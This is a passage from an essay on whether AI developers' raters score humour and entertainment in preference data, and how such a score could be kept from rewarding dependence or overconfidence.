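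Besides the overall mark from 1 to 7, contractors recorded on the form whether the answer failed to follow the instruction, ignored a stated constraint, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, or gave harmful advice. They also noted sexual or violent content, opinions and moral judgements. The form had no question about whether the answer was interesting, funny or dull.

OpenAI told its contractors to ask themselves, in borderline cases, which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help with the task. Many people would rather deal with a pleasant assistant than a dull one, so charm could decide a close comparison. It could also affect comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, because crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest reply based largely on their own idea of what that meant.

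OpenAI wrote in the first Model Spec that it intended the document to guide researchers and the people who label its training data. If it did, raters may have seen the lines about playfulness and gentle wit in 2025. OpenAI may instead have used those lines only with the models that generate or grade training examples, or only with the teams that test releases. In March 2026 it called the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and said it didn't describe the whole training process. It also said that personality and calibrated uncertainty often need different training techniques and fail in different ways, which is a reason to measure them separately. OpenAI evaluates personality and style, but hasn't said whether it includes either in a training reward.

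OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't appear to have published the forms their raters use now. In February 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told raters in internal documents to watch for "woke ideology", but the reporting concerned political bias, not jokes. xAI has made statements about Grok's wit, but we don't know whether its raters score it.

There are ordinary reasons for the secrecy. *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a 2024 commentary in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, notes that preference data are often tied up in complicated contracts with the companies that supply them. Releasing a reward model would also expose a developer to risks that outweigh the benefit to the few researchers able to study it. Neither reason applies strongly to the questions raters are asked. A company could publish the list of qualities its raters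 score, and whether each one affects training or only testing, without releasing any data. That list would show whether entertainment is a rated dimension.

### Sorting the reasons

The developers' reasons fall into six groups. A developer can respond to each by scoring entertainment separately, letting users choose how much they want, or excluding something from the reward. These responses can be combined. For example, SteerLM had a humour setting that depended on scores.

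| Reason | Separate score | User setting | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Weak case, since helpfulness covers much of it | Weak case | For tasks such as extracting data |
| Learning | Good case for interest, not for wit | Some case | For distracting details |
| Pleasure | Strong case | Strong case | No case |
| Dependence | Only for checking | Doesn't solve it | Of time spent and return visits |
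| Honesty | Only after an accuracy check | Doesn't solve it | Of jokes that mislead |
| Fit to context | Good case, if "too much" is an option | Good case | In settings where jokes are unwelcome |

In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI wanted the right facts and anecdotes to make answers both elegant and enjoyable. If an anecdote helps someone understand a tax rule, a rater should already give the answer a higher mark for helpfulness, and a separate score for entertainment would reward the same anecdote twice. NVIDIA left humour out of its ratings for the related reason that it adds nothing to many tasks.

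The argument for scoring entertainment value is stronger where helpfulness ratings miss a difference between replies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a new birdwatcher has seen small birds with yellow on them. The approved reply and one that OpenAI rejected as "transactional" both suggest warblers or goldfinches and mention how they fly. Raters might give the two similar marks for helpfulness, so a developer that cares about the difference would have to ask raters about it separately.

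In the section on curiosity, OpenAI treated an explanation that conveys wonder as better than an equally accurate dry one. That may be true, but OpenAI offered no evidence that people learn more from it. Educational psychologists have often found that "seductive details", which are interesting but irrelevant, make people learn less from a lesson. An interest score would reward such details.

A developer could run a small study to test whether people learn more from explanations that raters find interesting. One group would read the explanation raters found most interesting, another would read a plain version with the same facts, and both would take a quiz a week later. If the first group remembered more, the interest score would be worth training on for explanations. If that group remembered an anecdote about encryption but forgot how the keys work, the score would not be measuring how well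 the explanation teaches. The case for rating wit is weaker, because a pun about prime numbers needn't explain anything.

The developers' best argument for a separate entertainment score is that people value enjoyment for its own sake. OpenAI wanted humour to create "moments of joy", and xAI marketed Grok partly as fun. Scores for correctness and clarity don't measure enjoyment, and asking people is the most direct way to measure it.

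xAI's advice that people who hate humour should not use Grok assumes that they can use another model instead, but someone may want Grok's access to posts on X without its jokes. This is an argument for a humour slider. The developer would still need to know which answers are funny in order to train or test the slider, and a test should confirm that moving it changes the jokes but not the facts.

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn against holding people's attention for its own sake. This is a strong reason to exclude conversation length and return visits from the reward, but a weaker reason to exclude a rating of wit, since a person can enjoy a joke and then close the app. Still, a rater who reads one reply can't tell whether the user will come to depend on the model, so a score for wit could increase dependence without anyone noticing.

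Anthropic's own test is what people would endorse on reflection, which suggests a different measurement. A company could ask users a month later whether they were glad of the time they had spent with the assistant, and compare those whose assistants joked more with those whose assistants joked less. Letting users adjust the assistant's charm wouldn't be enough by itself, because someone who has become dependent may turn it up.

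**Honesty.** None of these developers argues that humour is dishonest, but the details of a joke can conflict with honesty, as when the one about cosmic rays implied feelings the model may not have. Confidence is harder to deal with. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told the model to avoid excessive hedging, and in March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Cutting the declarative phrasing is important because a model that only loses its caveats will sound surer than it should.

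Anthropic's constitution calls for calibrated confidence and would rule out sacrificing it to make an answer more charming. That supports checking accuracy and calibration first and counting entertainment only for answers that pass. A user setting for tone wouldn't remove the need for this check, since few people who ask for a playful tone want wrong answers.

OpenAI asked for humour that suits the occasion. In its examples, "Yo! What's up?" was wrong in reply to "Hello" and right in reply to "yooooooooo". A scale from "serious" to "humorous" gives the reply the same mark in both cases. It would be better to have raters read the whole conversation and then judge whether the reply has too little humour, about the right amount or too much. Training towards "about right" would not reward the model for continually adding jokes, and a reply with no joke could earn full marks.

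The question would also suit the two kinds of customer that developers serve. A bank could tell its raters that almost any joke is too much, and a party-planning app could tell its raters the opposite. Raters for a general assistant would have to guess what each user wanted, so their answers would be most reliable where the user had made it clear.
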